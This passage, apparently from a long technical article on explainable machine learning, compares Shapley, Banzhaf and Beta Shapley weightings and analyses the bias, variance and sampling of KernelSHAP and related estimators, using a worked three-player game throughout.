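| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 15 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 7.75 | 5.75 | 0.75 | 14.25 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, t = 2/3 | 1/9, 4/9, 4/9 | 9.33 | 7.33 | 1.33 | 18 |
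| Beta(4,1) | 10/15, 4/15, 1/15 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 9 |
| Beta(1,4) | 1/15, 4/15, 10/15 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 2 | 21.6 |

The Banzhaf value gives more weight to middle-sized coalitions, and this concentration increases with the number of players. With 50 players, about 95 per cent of its weight falls on coalitions of 18 to 31 others, compared with 28 per cent for the Shapley value. It splits interactions between pairs correctly but undervalues larger ones, because each player in a k-player interaction worth Δ gets Δ/2^(k−1) instead of Δ/k. If ten players create value only when all of them cooperate, together they receive about 2 per cent of that value.

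The Banzhaf value instead has a property called 2-efficiency, which means that if two players merge, the new player's value is the sum of their old ones. Merging A and B in the example gives a player with a Banzhaf value of 13.5, which is 7.75 + 5.75, but it also changes C's value from 0.75 to 1.5. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) suggests that the choice between 2-efficiency and efficiency may depend on the use.

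Adjusting the Banzhaf values to sum to 15 sacrifices another property. Multiplying each value by 15/14.25 gives 8.16, 6.05 and 0.79, but the factor differs from game to game, so the rule is no longer linear. Adding the missing 0.75 in equal parts gives 8, 6 and 1. But if a null player, who contributes nothing, joins the game, this method gives 7.94, 5.94, 0.94 and 0.19, so the null player gets a share. Adding equal parts produces the least-square value with equal weights. *The Least Square Nucleolus is a Normalized Banzhaf Value* (2014) establishes a similar link for a truncated version of this method.

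### LIME's distance kernel

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), gives a coalition of input features the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the coalition's distance from the complete input and σ is an adjustable width. Large coalitions therefore get the most weight.

The resulting target depends on the distance D and the width σ. Suppose D² is the number of absent features, and σ is set so that each absent feature halves a coalition's weight. An unconstrained fit to all eight coalitions in the example then returns the weighted Banzhaf value with t = 2/3, which is 9.33, 7.33 and 1.33 for the three features. This value satisfies the null-player axiom but not efficiency.

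The way LIME samples coalitions also affects the values it converges to. Ribeiro and colleagues first draw the number of features at random, then the features themselves, and their regression does not divide the weights by the resulting probabilities. If every size from 0 to 3 is equally likely, the same kernel gives 9.25, 7.25 and 1.25 in the limit, and null players no longer get exactly zero. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that LIME is equivalent to drawing coalitions in proportion to the kernel, but its proof assumes that LIME draws all coalitions with equal probability. LIME can also limit the explanation to a fixed number of features, and the rest then get no attribution.

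Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's heuristic weights violate efficiency (which they call local accuracy), their consistency condition, or both. *Explaining by Removing* treats the free choice of weights more as a strength, since the same regression can return Shapley values, Banzhaf values or simpler quantities. But users have to know which of these their weights produce.

### Leaving out some coalition sizes

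Truncation leaves out some coalition sizes, which is the same as giving them a weight of zero. *Explaining by Removing* works out two extreme cases without the efficiency constraint. Keeping only the full coalition and those that lack one player gives each player the loss their removal would cause, which is 13, 11 and 3 in the example. Keeping only the empty coalition and single players gives 4, 2 and 0. The first set sums to 27 and the second to 6. Efficiency requires a sum of 15, and imposing it spreads the difference equally among the players, which gives the 9, 7, −1 and 7, 5, 3 in the earlier table.

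Larger games allow more balanced truncations. With ten players, keeping only coalitions of sizes 1 and 9 still handles interactions between pairs correctly. But each member of a three-player interaction then gets 0.45 of the interaction's term instead of 0.33, and each of the seven outsiders loses 0.05. Keeping only size 5 reverses both errors, giving each member 0.25 and each outsider 0.036.

Truncation is common when the players are training examples, because a model trained on very few examples may be useless or undefined. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, found that the package OpenDataVal ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the model or dataset. They also describe a linear regression with 100 input variables, which has no unique solution when fitted to fewer than 100 records.

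There are several ways to "ignore" small coalitions, and they give different results. In the three-player game, giving single players zero weight in the constrained regression yields 9, 7 and −1. Omitting the first column of marginal contributions and averaging the other two yields 10, 8 and 1.5, which sum to 19.5. Treating single players as worth nothing, like the empty coalition, and then computing Shapley values yields 7, 6 and 2, which satisfy all four axioms for the altered game, not the original one.

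Diehl and Wilson tested this last method on real datasets, with thresholds of up to a tenth of the data. In a credit dataset, the choice of threshold could change the median example's payout by about five times the average payout, and some payouts by up to fifteen times, even though the model trained on the full dataset stayed the same. A valuer could therefore favour certain contributors by picking a threshold that looks reasonable.

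### Reasons for choosing other weights

Kwon and Zou deliberately replace the Shapley weights with weights such as Beta(4,1), which reduce the influence of large coalitions. One more training example barely changes a model that already has many, so marginal contributions to large coalitions are small and can be obscured by noise. In simulations with 500 examples, the signal-to-noise ratio generally fell as coalitions grew. In another test, they flipped the labels of 10 per cent of 200 examples. Mislabelled examples contributed clearly less than correct ones to small coalitions, but the difference disappeared in large ones.

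Small coalitions have problems too, and Beta(4,1) makes those problems worse by giving small coalitions more weight. In a large game, coalitions with fewer than a tenth of the players get 10 per cent of the weight in the Shapley value, about 34 per cent in Beta(4,1), and almost none in the Banzhaf value. This fits Diehl and Wilson's finding that Banzhaf rankings were much more stable than Shapley rankings when they changed the treatment of small coalitions.

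The evidence on other changes is mixed. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) compared rankings under different measures of a model's performance and found the Banzhaf value more robust than the Shapley value and Beta(4,1) on nearly every dataset. Diehl and Wilson found the Banzhaf value about as unstable as the Shapley value when they transformed the performance score or changed the relative cost of errors. The two papers measure stability differently, so the Banzhaf value's advantage is best supported for small coalitions, which it gives little weight.

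Kwon and Zou also argue that efficiency is unnecessary in machine learning, where the aim is often to rank examples and discard the worst. Doubling every value, for example, changes the sum but not the order. But their method can also change the order, which is the point of reducing the noise. (In the three-player game no semivalue can change the order, because A adds more than B, and B more than C, at every coalition size.) In their tests, the new rankings were often more useful for tasks such as finding mislabelled data, but this does not show that the new values are better estimates of the Shapley value.

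Such results should therefore carry another name. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) classifies Beta Shapley and the Banzhaf value as alternative valuation rules, and *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that every data value depends on both a measure of worth and a choice of weights. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same point about input features and propose a checklist for reporting such assumptions. The name matters most when money is involved. Someone who hears that A's "Shapley value" is 5.4 will expect the other players to receive 9.6 in total, but under Beta(4,1) they receive 3.6.

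Dropping efficiency also makes the regression harder to estimate, because the sum of the shares is no longer known in advance. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* notes that regressions for values other than the Shapley value typically have to estimate this sum, which adds another source of error.

### Weights on players

The term "weighted Shapley value" is ambiguous. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) uses it for values that come from weighting coalitions in the regression. In economics, it usually refers to a rule that weights the players, so that the members of a coalition split its interaction term in proportion to their weights instead of equally.

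Suppose A is a household of two people and B and C are single people, so the weights are 2, 1 and 1. A gets 4 + 4 + 1.5 = 9.5, B gets 2 + 2 + 0.75 = 4.75, and C gets 0.75. The rule satisfies efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom, but not symmetry, because two players with identical marginal contributions can get different shares. This can't happen when the weights depend only on coalition size. C's share falls here because C gets a smaller part of the 3 that it helps to produce, whereas the coalition weights of 1 and 3 lowered it because of an interaction between A and B.

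## Fitting the regression to a sample of coalitions

KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of coalitions instead of all 2^n. Covert and Lee set out the steps, here for a game with v(∅) = 0:

1. Evaluate the full coalition, so that the shares can be made to sum to v(N).
2. Draw a size s between 1 and n − 1 with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), then pick s players at random. Each coalition's probability is then proportional to its weight in the Shapley kernel.
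3. Repeat until there are K draws, S_1 to S_K, and evaluate v for each.
4. Choose the amounts x_i that minimise

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[v(S_k)-x(S_k)\bigr]^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x(N)=v(N)$$

A coalition drawn twice counts twice in the fit, but v needs to be evaluated for it only once. When the players are input features, software often fills in the absent features as if they were independent of the present ones. That choice is part of the definition of v, which is fixed before the regression is fitted.

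### Very small samples

There are n unknown shares and one constraint, so the fit needs at least n − 1 coalitions. Suppose that in the three-player game these are {A} and {B}, worth 4 and 2. The fit then gives A 4, B 2, and C the remaining 9, although C's Shapley value is 1. Nothing in the output looks wrong, because the shares sum to 15 and the fit matches both sampled worths exactly. But the sample doesn't include the worth of A and B together, so the constraint assigns the whole remainder to C, the only player in neither sampled coalition.

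Other pairs of coalitions give very different shares:

| Coalitions sampled | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| A and AB | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| B and AB | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| AC and BC | 13 | 11 | −9 |

The second row shows what the players receive when they join in the order A, B, C. A coalition and its complement, such as A and BC, do not determine the shares, because both carry information only about A. Across the twelve pairs that do determine them, C's share ranges from −9 to 9, but the average shares are exactly 8, 6 and 1, so the 9 is due to variance, not bias.

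### Where the bias comes from

The solution depends on two averages over the sample. The matrix Â contains the fraction of draws that include each pair of players and, on its diagonal, the fraction that include each player. Each player's entry in the vector b̂ is the average of v(S) over all draws, counting draws without that player as zero. KernelSHAP multiplies the inverse of Â by b̂ and adjusts the result to satisfy the constraint.

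Both averages are unbiased, but the estimate computed from them can still be biased. The estimate uses the inverse of Â, and the average of an inverse generally differs from the inverse of the average. For example, a number that is equally likely to be 1 or 3 has an average of 2, but its reciprocal has an average of 2/3, not 1/2. Â and b̂ also come from the same draws, so their errors are related, and the average of their product is not the product of their averages. For these reasons, Covert and Lee could not establish whether KernelSHAP is unbiased, though they proved that it is consistent.

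Only interactions among three or more players can cause bias. For any fixed sample, the fit is linear in v, so its average over all samples is too. This average also satisfies efficiency and symmetry, is correct for additive games, and gives each coalition the same influence as its complement. It is therefore a least-square value with equal weights on sizes s and n − s in the closed formula, and such weights handle pairwise interactions correctly. With three players, the only weights of this kind are those of the Shapley kernel, so KernelSHAP is unbiased in every three-player game.

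Adding a player D who contributes nothing to any coalition is enough to create bias. The Shapley values are now 8, 6, 1 and 0. Averaged over all samples of three draws that determine the shares, KernelSHAP's estimates are 8.007, 6.007, 1.007 and −0.021. The bias comes entirely from the interaction term of 3 among A, B and C. It is tiny compared with the standard deviation of A's estimate, 4.7. In larger samples, this kind of bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K and the standard deviation in proportion to 1/√K, so the bias becomes even smaller relative to the standard deviation.

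### The unbiased version

The matrix Â estimates something already known. The sampling probabilities determine how often two players appear together, whatever the game. Covert and Lee's unbiased KernelSHAP uses these exact probabilities and estimates only b. Each player appears in half of the draws on average. If two given players appear together with probability q, the estimate simplifies to

$$\bar\phi_i=\frac{v(N)}{n}+\frac{\bar b_i-\bar b_{\text{avg}}}{1/2-q}$$

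where b̄_avg is the average of the b̄_i over players. This is linear in b̄, which is unbiased, so the estimate is unbiased too.

In the three-player game, q = 1/6. A single draw of AB gives b̄ = (12, 12, 0) and shares of 17, 17 and −19, while a draw of C gives shares of 5, 5 and 5. The shares average 8, 6 and 1 over the six possible draws.

The unbiased version usually has a higher variance than KernelSHAP. In the additive game with amounts 8, 6 and 1, KernelSHAP is exact as soon as the sample determines the shares. The unbiased version gives 10, 7 and −2 from draws of A and B, because it does not use the fact that an additive game fits those draws perfectly. In the original game, the variances of the three shares sum to about 87/K for KernelSHAP in large samples and 158/K for the unbiased version.

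But this ordering does not hold for every game. Suppose only the full coalition is worth anything, say 15. Every sampled coalition is then worth zero, and the unbiased version always returns the correct values of 5, 5 and 5, whereas KernelSHAP returns 0, 0 and 15 if the sample consists of A alone and B alone.

### The measured bias and variance

Covert and Lee compared KernelSHAP with its unbiased version on one prediction by a model trained on census income data. They ran each method 250 times and split the mean squared error into variance and squared bias. Variance accounted for nearly all the error of both methods, and KernelSHAP's variance was much lower. They concluded that KernelSHAP's bias is negligible and recommended it over the unbiased version.

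They then repeated the comparison on 100 predictions from each of three datasets, with 100 runs of 256 samples per prediction. The average variances were as follows.

| | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased version | 0.0208 | 0.0125 | 0.2561 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |

KernelSHAP's measured squared bias was 0.0000 in all three cases. The unbiased version's was 0.0002, 0.0001 and 0.0026, although its true bias is zero. These nonzero values are about a hundredth of the variances, which is what chance alone produces when averaging 100 runs.

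The results are good evidence for using KernelSHAP with a few hundred samples to explain similar models, but they don't prove that it is unbiased. Rounding to four decimals could hide a squared bias of up to 0.00005, which is less than a tenth of KernelSHAP's variance in the first two datasets but perhaps a third in the German credit data. The results also don't show that the bias is small for samples barely larger than n, or for games with strong interactions among many players.

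The comparison also overstates the variance that an unbiased estimate must have. Covert and Lee's formula corrects for the worth of the empty coalition only on average, instead of subtracting it from each sampled worth. Adding 100 to every worth in the three-player game leaves the Shapley values unchanged but raises the unbiased version's variance about 400-fold. Subtracting v(∅) first avoids this and keeps the estimate unbiased. Also subtracting an equal share of v(N) for each member reduces the variance in the example from 158/K to 113/K. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, found that a similar adjustment improved accuracy in practice.

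Papers differ in what they mean by "bias". *Shapley Values* (2025) tests KernelSHAP on a four-player game and uses the word for the average absolute difference between the estimates and the true value. An unbiased method with any variance would also score above zero on that measure.

### Repeated draws

Covert and Lee suggest stopping sampling when the largest standard deviation among the shares falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1 per cent, of the gap between the largest and smallest share. They estimate KernelSHAP's standard deviation by comparing fits to separate parts of the sample. This rule measures only variance, so it cannot detect bias. In the three-player game it would require about 7,100 draws, even though there are only six coalitions to draw.

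This happens because KernelSHAP weights each coalition by how often it was drawn, which depends partly on chance. Suppose seven draws produce AB twice and each of the other five coalitions once. The worth of every coalition is now known, but AB counts double, so the fit returns 7.75, 5.75 and 1.5 instead of 8, 6 and 1.

In *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, Olsen and Jullum (2024) replace these random counts with deterministic weights. In their tests, the best version needed 5 to 50 per cent fewer evaluations than the Python library SHAP to reach the same accuracy. The change needs no extra evaluations of v, because it only affects how the regression uses worths it already has.

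One can also avoid drawing the same coalition repeatedly. KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition of a given size when the budget allows, and samples from the remaining sizes (*RelShap*, 2026). The R package *kernelshap* computes exact values for up to eight features by default. For more features, it combines exact calculation with sampling in complementary pairs. The method in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) draws each coalition at most once, so standard methods for finite populations can be used to estimate the variance. Its accuracy was similar to that of an established R package that samples with replacement, so the main gain is the variance estimate.

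### Leverage-score sampling

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a reasonable guess, but regression theory offers a more principled choice. The leverage score of an observation measures how much it can influence a least-squares fit. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, show that in the Shapley regression, a coalition of size s has the leverage score

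$$\ell(S)=\binom{n}{s}^{-1}$$

The score is the kernel weight multiplied by s(n − s), up to a constant. The factor s(n − s) is largest for coalitions of half the players, which give the most information about how the shares differ. The scores of all coalitions of one size sum to 1, so we can sample in proportion to them without listing all 2^n scores, by choosing a size uniformly from 1 to n − 1 and then a random coalition of that size.

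With 50 players, about 23 per cent of the coalitions KernelSHAP draws have 1 or 49 players, compared with 4 per cent under leverage-score sampling. Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, adjusts the regression weights to correct for this difference and draws coalitions in complementary pairs, without replacement.

They prove that a number of evaluations of order

$$n\log\frac{n}{\delta}+\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

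is enough for the following guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted squared misfit over all coalitions is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible. The budget therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of players.

This guarantee limits the misfit of the regression, and how much error it allows in the shares depends on the game. In the three-player game, the squared misfits of the best fit sum to 87, and moving away from the Shapley values raises this sum by twice the total squared error in the shares. With ε = 0.1, the sum can rise by 8.7, so the squared errors in the shares can total up to 4.35, and one player's share could be wrong by about 1.7. In an additive game, the best fit has zero misfit, so the guarantee allows no error.

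Musco and Witter express this dependence through a ratio, γ:

$$\sum_i(\tilde\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\le\varepsilon\gamma\sum_i\phi_i^2,\qquad
\gamma=\frac{\sum_S w(|S|)\,[v(S)-\phi(S)]^2}{\sum_S w(|S|)\,[\phi(S)-|S|\,v(N)/n]^2}$$

Here φ̃_i is the estimate, φ(S) is the sum of the Shapley values of the members of S, and the sums run over all coalitions except the empty and full ones. The numerator measures how far the game is from additive, and the denominator measures how far the Shapley values are from an equal division. In the example, γ = 87/52, or about 1.7. Musco and Witter found that the error of every regression method they tested rose with γ, so the dependence on γ appears in practice as well as in the proof.

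The guarantee's constants are unspecified, and γ depends on the worth of every coalition. For a fixed δ and a large budget, ε is proportional to n/m, so halving the error still takes about four times as many evaluations. Reducing δ from 10 to 1 per cent multiplies the second term by ten. The proof covers a version that samples a random number of coalitions of each size, but the released software fixes those numbers. Musco and Witter believe the guarantee also holds for the software but have not proved it.

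On eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's version of KernelSHAP. Its advantage over basic KernelSHAP was larger, but much of that came from pairing, which reduced the error by a factor of four or more.

### A guarantee for KernelSHAP itself

No comparable guarantee for KernelSHAP was known when Musco and Witter first submitted their paper. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues gave one in June 2025 by analysing a family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, its unbiased version and Leverage SHAP. The methods differ in how they draw coalitions and in whether they solve a regression on the sample or use the exact matrix.

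For the regression methods, the number of samples needed to bring the error in the fit below ε is of order

$$\frac{R}{\delta\varepsilon^2}+\eta\log\frac{n}{\delta}$$

R is a weighted sum of squared misfits, so it is zero for an additive game. For methods that use the exact matrix, the corresponding quantity depends on the full worths, including the part that an additive game can explain. This is consistent with the higher variance that Covert and Lee measured.

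The second term reflects how well the sampling covers the directions in which the shares could move. The number η is the largest ratio of a coalition's leverage score to its sampling probability. With 50 players, η is 49 for leverage-score sampling, which is the lowest possible value, and 112 for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP's disadvantage in this term is modest and grows only logarithmically with the number of players.

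Neither scheme is best for every game, because R also depends on where the misfits are. If they are largest in very small and very large coalitions, drawing those coalitions more often can reduce the error. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues found leverage-score sampling more accurate than kernel sampling on their datasets, but they also constructed a game in which a compromise between the two was much better than either. They acknowledge that users cannot calculate the bounds for their own game, because the bounds include quantities that depend on all the worths.

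### Software defaults that add bias

The results above are for the regression without additional penalties. Software often adds penalties, with effects that range from trivial to large. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), for example, enforces efficiency through a weight of 10^6 instead of an exact constraint, and adds a penalty of 10^−8 on squared shares for numerical stability. Settings like these would change the shares in the three-player game by a few millionths.

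The L1 penalty in the Python library SHAP matters much more. An L1 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the shares' absolute values to the error that the regression minimizes, which pushes small shares to exactly zero. SHAP's current documentation gives the default as "num_features(10)", which selects ten players and leaves the rest with no credit. Until version 0.47.0, the default was "auto", which applied a penalty only if the sample covered less than 20 per cent of the possible coalitions.

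By default, the library uses a budget of 2n + 2,048 evaluations. With this budget, the old rule applied a penalty to games with 14 or more players, while the new one affects any game with more than ten. With 11 players, the budget of 2,070 covers all 2,046 coalitions other than the empty and full ones, so the exact Shapley values can be computed, but the documented rule still gives one player a value of zero.

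The documentation calls the procedure a "debiased lasso". A lasso is a regression with an L1 penalty, which sets some players' shares to zero and shrinks the rest. Debiasing refits the regression to the selected players without the penalty. This removes the shrinkage but does not restore the players left out, and the efficiency constraint transfers their credit to those who remain.

If the sample includes every coalition, the new fit splits the omitted players' combined credit equally among the selected players. This is because the squared misfit rises in proportion to the squared distance from the Shapley values, so the fit is the closest set of shares that gives the omitted players zero. In the three-player game, keeping only A and B gives 8.5, 6.5 and 0. Evaluating more coalitions cannot correct this error.

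The error can be large when many players have small shares. Suppose ten players have Shapley values of 5 each and ninety have 0.1 each. If the method keeps only the first ten, it gives them 5.9 each, which overstates their shares by 18 per cent, and it omits the other players' combined share of 9. If the small shares are instead positive and negative and sum to zero, the ten large shares are correct, but the small ones are still wrong. With a limited sample, the choice of players also varies between runs, so a player near the cutoff may receive credit in one run and none in the next.

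The penalty can still be worthwhile when only a few players matter and the budget is small compared with n, because estimating ten shares requires fewer coalitions than estimating a thousand. But the idea that only a few players matter is an assumption about the game, and users should make it deliberately. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation, for a package with the same setting, lists 0 or False as the values that switch the penalty off. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues ran the SHAP library without the penalty, so the accuracy they report for KernelSHAP may differ from what users get with the default settings.

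## Paired coalitions and polynomial surrogates

Paired sampling evaluates each sampled coalition along with its complement. Covert and Lee proposed it for KernelSHAP to reduce variance, and most of the accurate regression methods now use it. The reason it works so well was unclear until 2025 and 2026.

In the regression, the shares sum to v(N), so a coalition and its complement both carry information about the same number, x(S). Take the pair A and BC. A is worth 4 alone, which suggests a share of 4. BC is worth 2, which leaves 13 of the 15 for A. Least squares settles on the midpoint, 8.5. In general, a pair gives

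$$x(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(N)-v(S^c)}{2}$$

where S^c is the complement of S. The pair B and AC gives B 6.5, and the pair C and AB gives C 1.5. These midpoints sum to 16.5, so they cannot all be shares of 15. But two pairs are enough to determine the shares, because the constraint supplies the third.

| Pairs evaluated | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/BC and B/AC | 8.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| A/BC and C/AB | 8.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
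| B/AC and C/AB | 7 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Average of the three rows | 8 | 6 | 1 |

The average is the true Shapley value, so the error in each row is variance, not bias. The squared errors in each row sum to 1.5. For the other twelve ways to choose four of the six coalitions, the squared errors sum to 16 on average.

All the remaining error comes from the interaction term of 3 among A, B and C. Without it, ABC would be worth 12 and the midpoints would be 7, 5 and 0. These sum to 12, so any two pairs would give the exact Shapley values. This works because, when two players have an interaction worth Δ, the midpoint for a coalition containing one of them includes Δ/2, which is that player's correct share. When three players are in the interaction, the midpoint for a coalition containing one of them still includes Δ/2, but the correct share is Δ/3. Here Δ is 3, so A's midpoint is 8.5 instead of 8.

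Mayer and Wüthrich proved in *Shapley Values* (2025) that paired KernelSHAP is exact for every game whose interactions involve at most two players. Any n − 1 linearly independent coalitions and their complements are enough. For 50 players, that is 98 evaluations besides the full coalition.

They also propose a test for interactions among three or more players, concluding that there are none if every such choice of coalitions gives the same shares. This conclusion is slightly too strong. Suppose that in a four-player game, coalitions of one or three players are worth 1 and all others are worth 0. This game has interactions among three and four players, but paired KernelSHAP returns the correct share of zero for every player from every sample.

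### The odd and even parts of a game

The four-player game passes the test because each coalition is worth as much as its complement. Any game splits into a part with this property, called the even part, and an odd part that changes sign between a coalition and its complement:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}$$

| Coalition | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
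|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Odd part | −7.5 | 1 | −1 | −6 | 6 | 1 | −1 | 7.5 |
| Even part | 7.5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |

The even part gives every player a Shapley value of zero. The proof pairs each joining order with its reverse. If player i joins the set P in one order, i joins all the players outside P ∪ {i} in the reverse order. In an even game, the worth changes from v(P) to v(P ∪ {i}) in the first order and from v(P ∪ {i}) to v(P) in the second, so i's two marginal contributions cancel. In the example, A's marginal contribution in the even part is −4.5 when A joins first and 4.5 when A joins last. By linearity, the game's Shapley values are those of its odd part.

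Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, use this fact to explain paired sampling. Suppose a fit misses the odd part of S by o and the even part by e. Its misfit is then e + o on S and e − o on the complement, and the squares sum to

$$(e+o)^2+(e-o)^2=2e^2+2o^2$$

No term contains both e and o, so the regression fits the two parts separately, and the even part cannot affect the shares. This holds for any paired sample, however small, as long as the surrogate can adjust its odd and even parts independently and both coalitions in each pair have the same weight. The Shapley kernel gives them equal weight in principle, but when a program draws coalitions individually, random differences in how often each is drawn can make the weights unequal. Olsen and Jullum note that pairing keeps the two weights equal.

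In the three-player game, the even part accounts for 85.5 of the total squared misfit of 87, and the odd part for 1.5. In large samples, replacing K single draws with K/2 pairs therefore cuts the summed variance of the three shares from about 87/K to about 3/K.

### When pairing does not help

Each pair uses two evaluations, so pairing has lower variance than the same number of independent draws only if the even part contributes more variance than the odd part. In an additive game, KernelSHAP is exact from n − 1 suitable coalitions, and their complements add no information, so pairing doubles the number of evaluations. If the misfit is entirely odd, pairing doubles the variance for a given number of evaluations.

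Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases KernelSHAP's variance in large samples, but they compare K pairs with K single coalitions, which take half as many evaluations. Covert and Lee account for the extra evaluations, but their proof covers only the unbiased version of KernelSHAP and requires a condition on the game. They found a similar improvement for ordinary KernelSHAP in practice. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues say that pairing has no guaranteed advantage, although it improved accuracy on every dataset in their comparison.

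Olsen and Jullum attribute the lower variance to a negative correlation between the worths of a coalition and its complement. That correlation cannot fully explain the lower variance for the regression. In an additive game the two worths always sum to v(N), so their correlation is perfectly negative, yet pairing has no benefit. The benefit depends on whether the two misfits are similar, as they are for A and BC in the example, at −4 and −5.

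Liu and colleagues show that the Banzhaf value and Beta Shapley values with symmetric weights also depend only on differences between a coalition and its complement. Beta(4,1) does not have this property. A's value of 5.4 under Beta(4,1) is the sum of 8.1 from the odd part and −2.7 from the even part, so a method that discards the even part would return 8.1, which is 50% too high.

### Pairing joining orders

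Pairing is a form of antithetic sampling, which draws samples in pairs whose errors tend to cancel. For joining orders, *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) describes a simple version that evaluates each order and its reverse. A, B and C contribute 4, 8 and 3 in the order A, B, C, and 13, 2 and 0 in the reverse order. The averages are 8.5, 5 and 1.5, which match the shares in the second row of the first table.

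This agreement holds in general. An order and its reverse pass through n − 1 complementary pairs of coalitions, and averaging each player's marginal contributions over the two orders gives the same values as paired regression on those pairs. One order and its reverse therefore give exact Shapley values for any game with only pairwise interactions. The SHAP library's manual already stated this, and Mayer and Wüthrich proved it.

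The two methods differ when a game has larger interactions. If we again add the null player D to the three-player game, D receives nothing in any joining order. But if the paired regression uses A, B, C and their complements, the midpoints are again 8.5, 6.5 and 1.5, and the constraint gives D a value of −1.5. The error from the interaction among A, B and C therefore also affects D, which is not part of that interaction.

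Mayer and Wüthrich found the same effect in a five-player game in which the first two players do not interact with the other three. One order and its reverse gave both players their exact shares, while paired KernelSHAP with 100 random pairs gave the first player −0.859 instead of −0.815. They also proved that if the players form groups that do not interact with each other, even a single order gives each group the correct total, though it may divide that total wrongly within the group.

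In one ten-player game, however, paired regression was more efficient than paired joining orders after adjusting for the number of evaluations. The orders had lower variance per sample, but each sample required about ten times as many evaluations.

### Regression with interaction terms

Pairing removes the error from pairwise interactions without estimating them. Another approach is to include interactions in the surrogate. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, fit a polynomial that has a coefficient c_T for every single player and for any chosen set of larger coalitions. A coefficient counts towards a coalition's fitted worth only if all the members of T are present. Over all coalitions, the regression minimises

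$$\sum_{\emptyset\ne S\ne N}w(|S|)\Bigl[v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S}c_T\Bigr]^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_Tc_T=v(N)$$

where w is the Shapley kernel and v(∅) = 0. The players in T then split its coefficient equally, as they would an interaction term, so each receives c_T/|T|. In practice, PolySHAP fits the coefficients to a sample of coalitions and corrects the weights for the sampling probabilities.

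Suppose the surrogate for the three-player game has terms for A, B, C and AB. Fitting it to all the coalitions gives coefficients of 3.5, 1.5, 1 and 9. A and B each receive half of the AB coefficient, so A receives 3.5 + 4.5 = 8, B receives 1.5 + 4.5 = 6, and C receives 1. These are the exact Shapley values, although the surrogate has no term for ABC.

If we now replace the AB term with one for AC, the coefficients for A, B, C and AC become 5, 6, −2 and 6, and the shares are still 8, 6 and 1. The coefficients are poor estimates of the original game's interaction terms, since AC gets 6 although its interaction term is zero.

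The shares are exact for any choice of terms because least-squares fitting is a projection. The additive games that satisfy the constraint lie within the space of polynomials that satisfy it, so projecting the game onto the polynomials and then onto the additive games gives the same result as projecting it directly onto the additive games. The original game and its polynomial fit therefore have the same best additive fit. By the theorem behind KernelSHAP, the amounts in that fit are the Shapley values of both.

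PolySHAP's constraint and kernel weights prevent misspecification bias, so it is consistent even when its terms cannot represent v. The earlier surrogate, by contrast, matched the worths of single players and pairs but did not use the worth of the full coalition, and it returned 7, 5 and 0.

The choice of terms still matters when only a sample of coalitions is used, because the surrogate's misfit then causes error in the estimates. Over all coalitions, the squared misfits sum to 87 for the additive surrogate, 51 with the AC term and 6 with the AB term. Useful terms can greatly reduce the error, but each one adds a coefficient to estimate.

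The number of coefficients also limits the method. With 50 players, a surrogate with all terms up to pairs has 1,275 coefficients, and adding all triples raises this to 20,875. The budget must be at least about as large as the number of coefficients, d, and solving the regression takes time of order md² + d³. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco therefore also allow surrogates that include only some of the terms. In their tests with 60 or more players, they could include only a small fraction of the triples, and the improvement was modest.

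### Earlier k-additive surrogates

A k-additive game has no interactions among more than k players. Before PolySHAP, Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022) fitted such games to sampled coalitions in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*. Their method gives equal weight to all coalitions except the empty and full ones, and they acknowledge that it may not return exact Shapley values even after evaluating every coalition.

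In the four-player game with D, a surrogate with terms up to pairs returns the least-square value with equal weights, which wrongly gives D 0.19. A larger sample does not remove this misspecification bias. (With only three players the error disappears, because the Shapley kernel also gives equal weights.)

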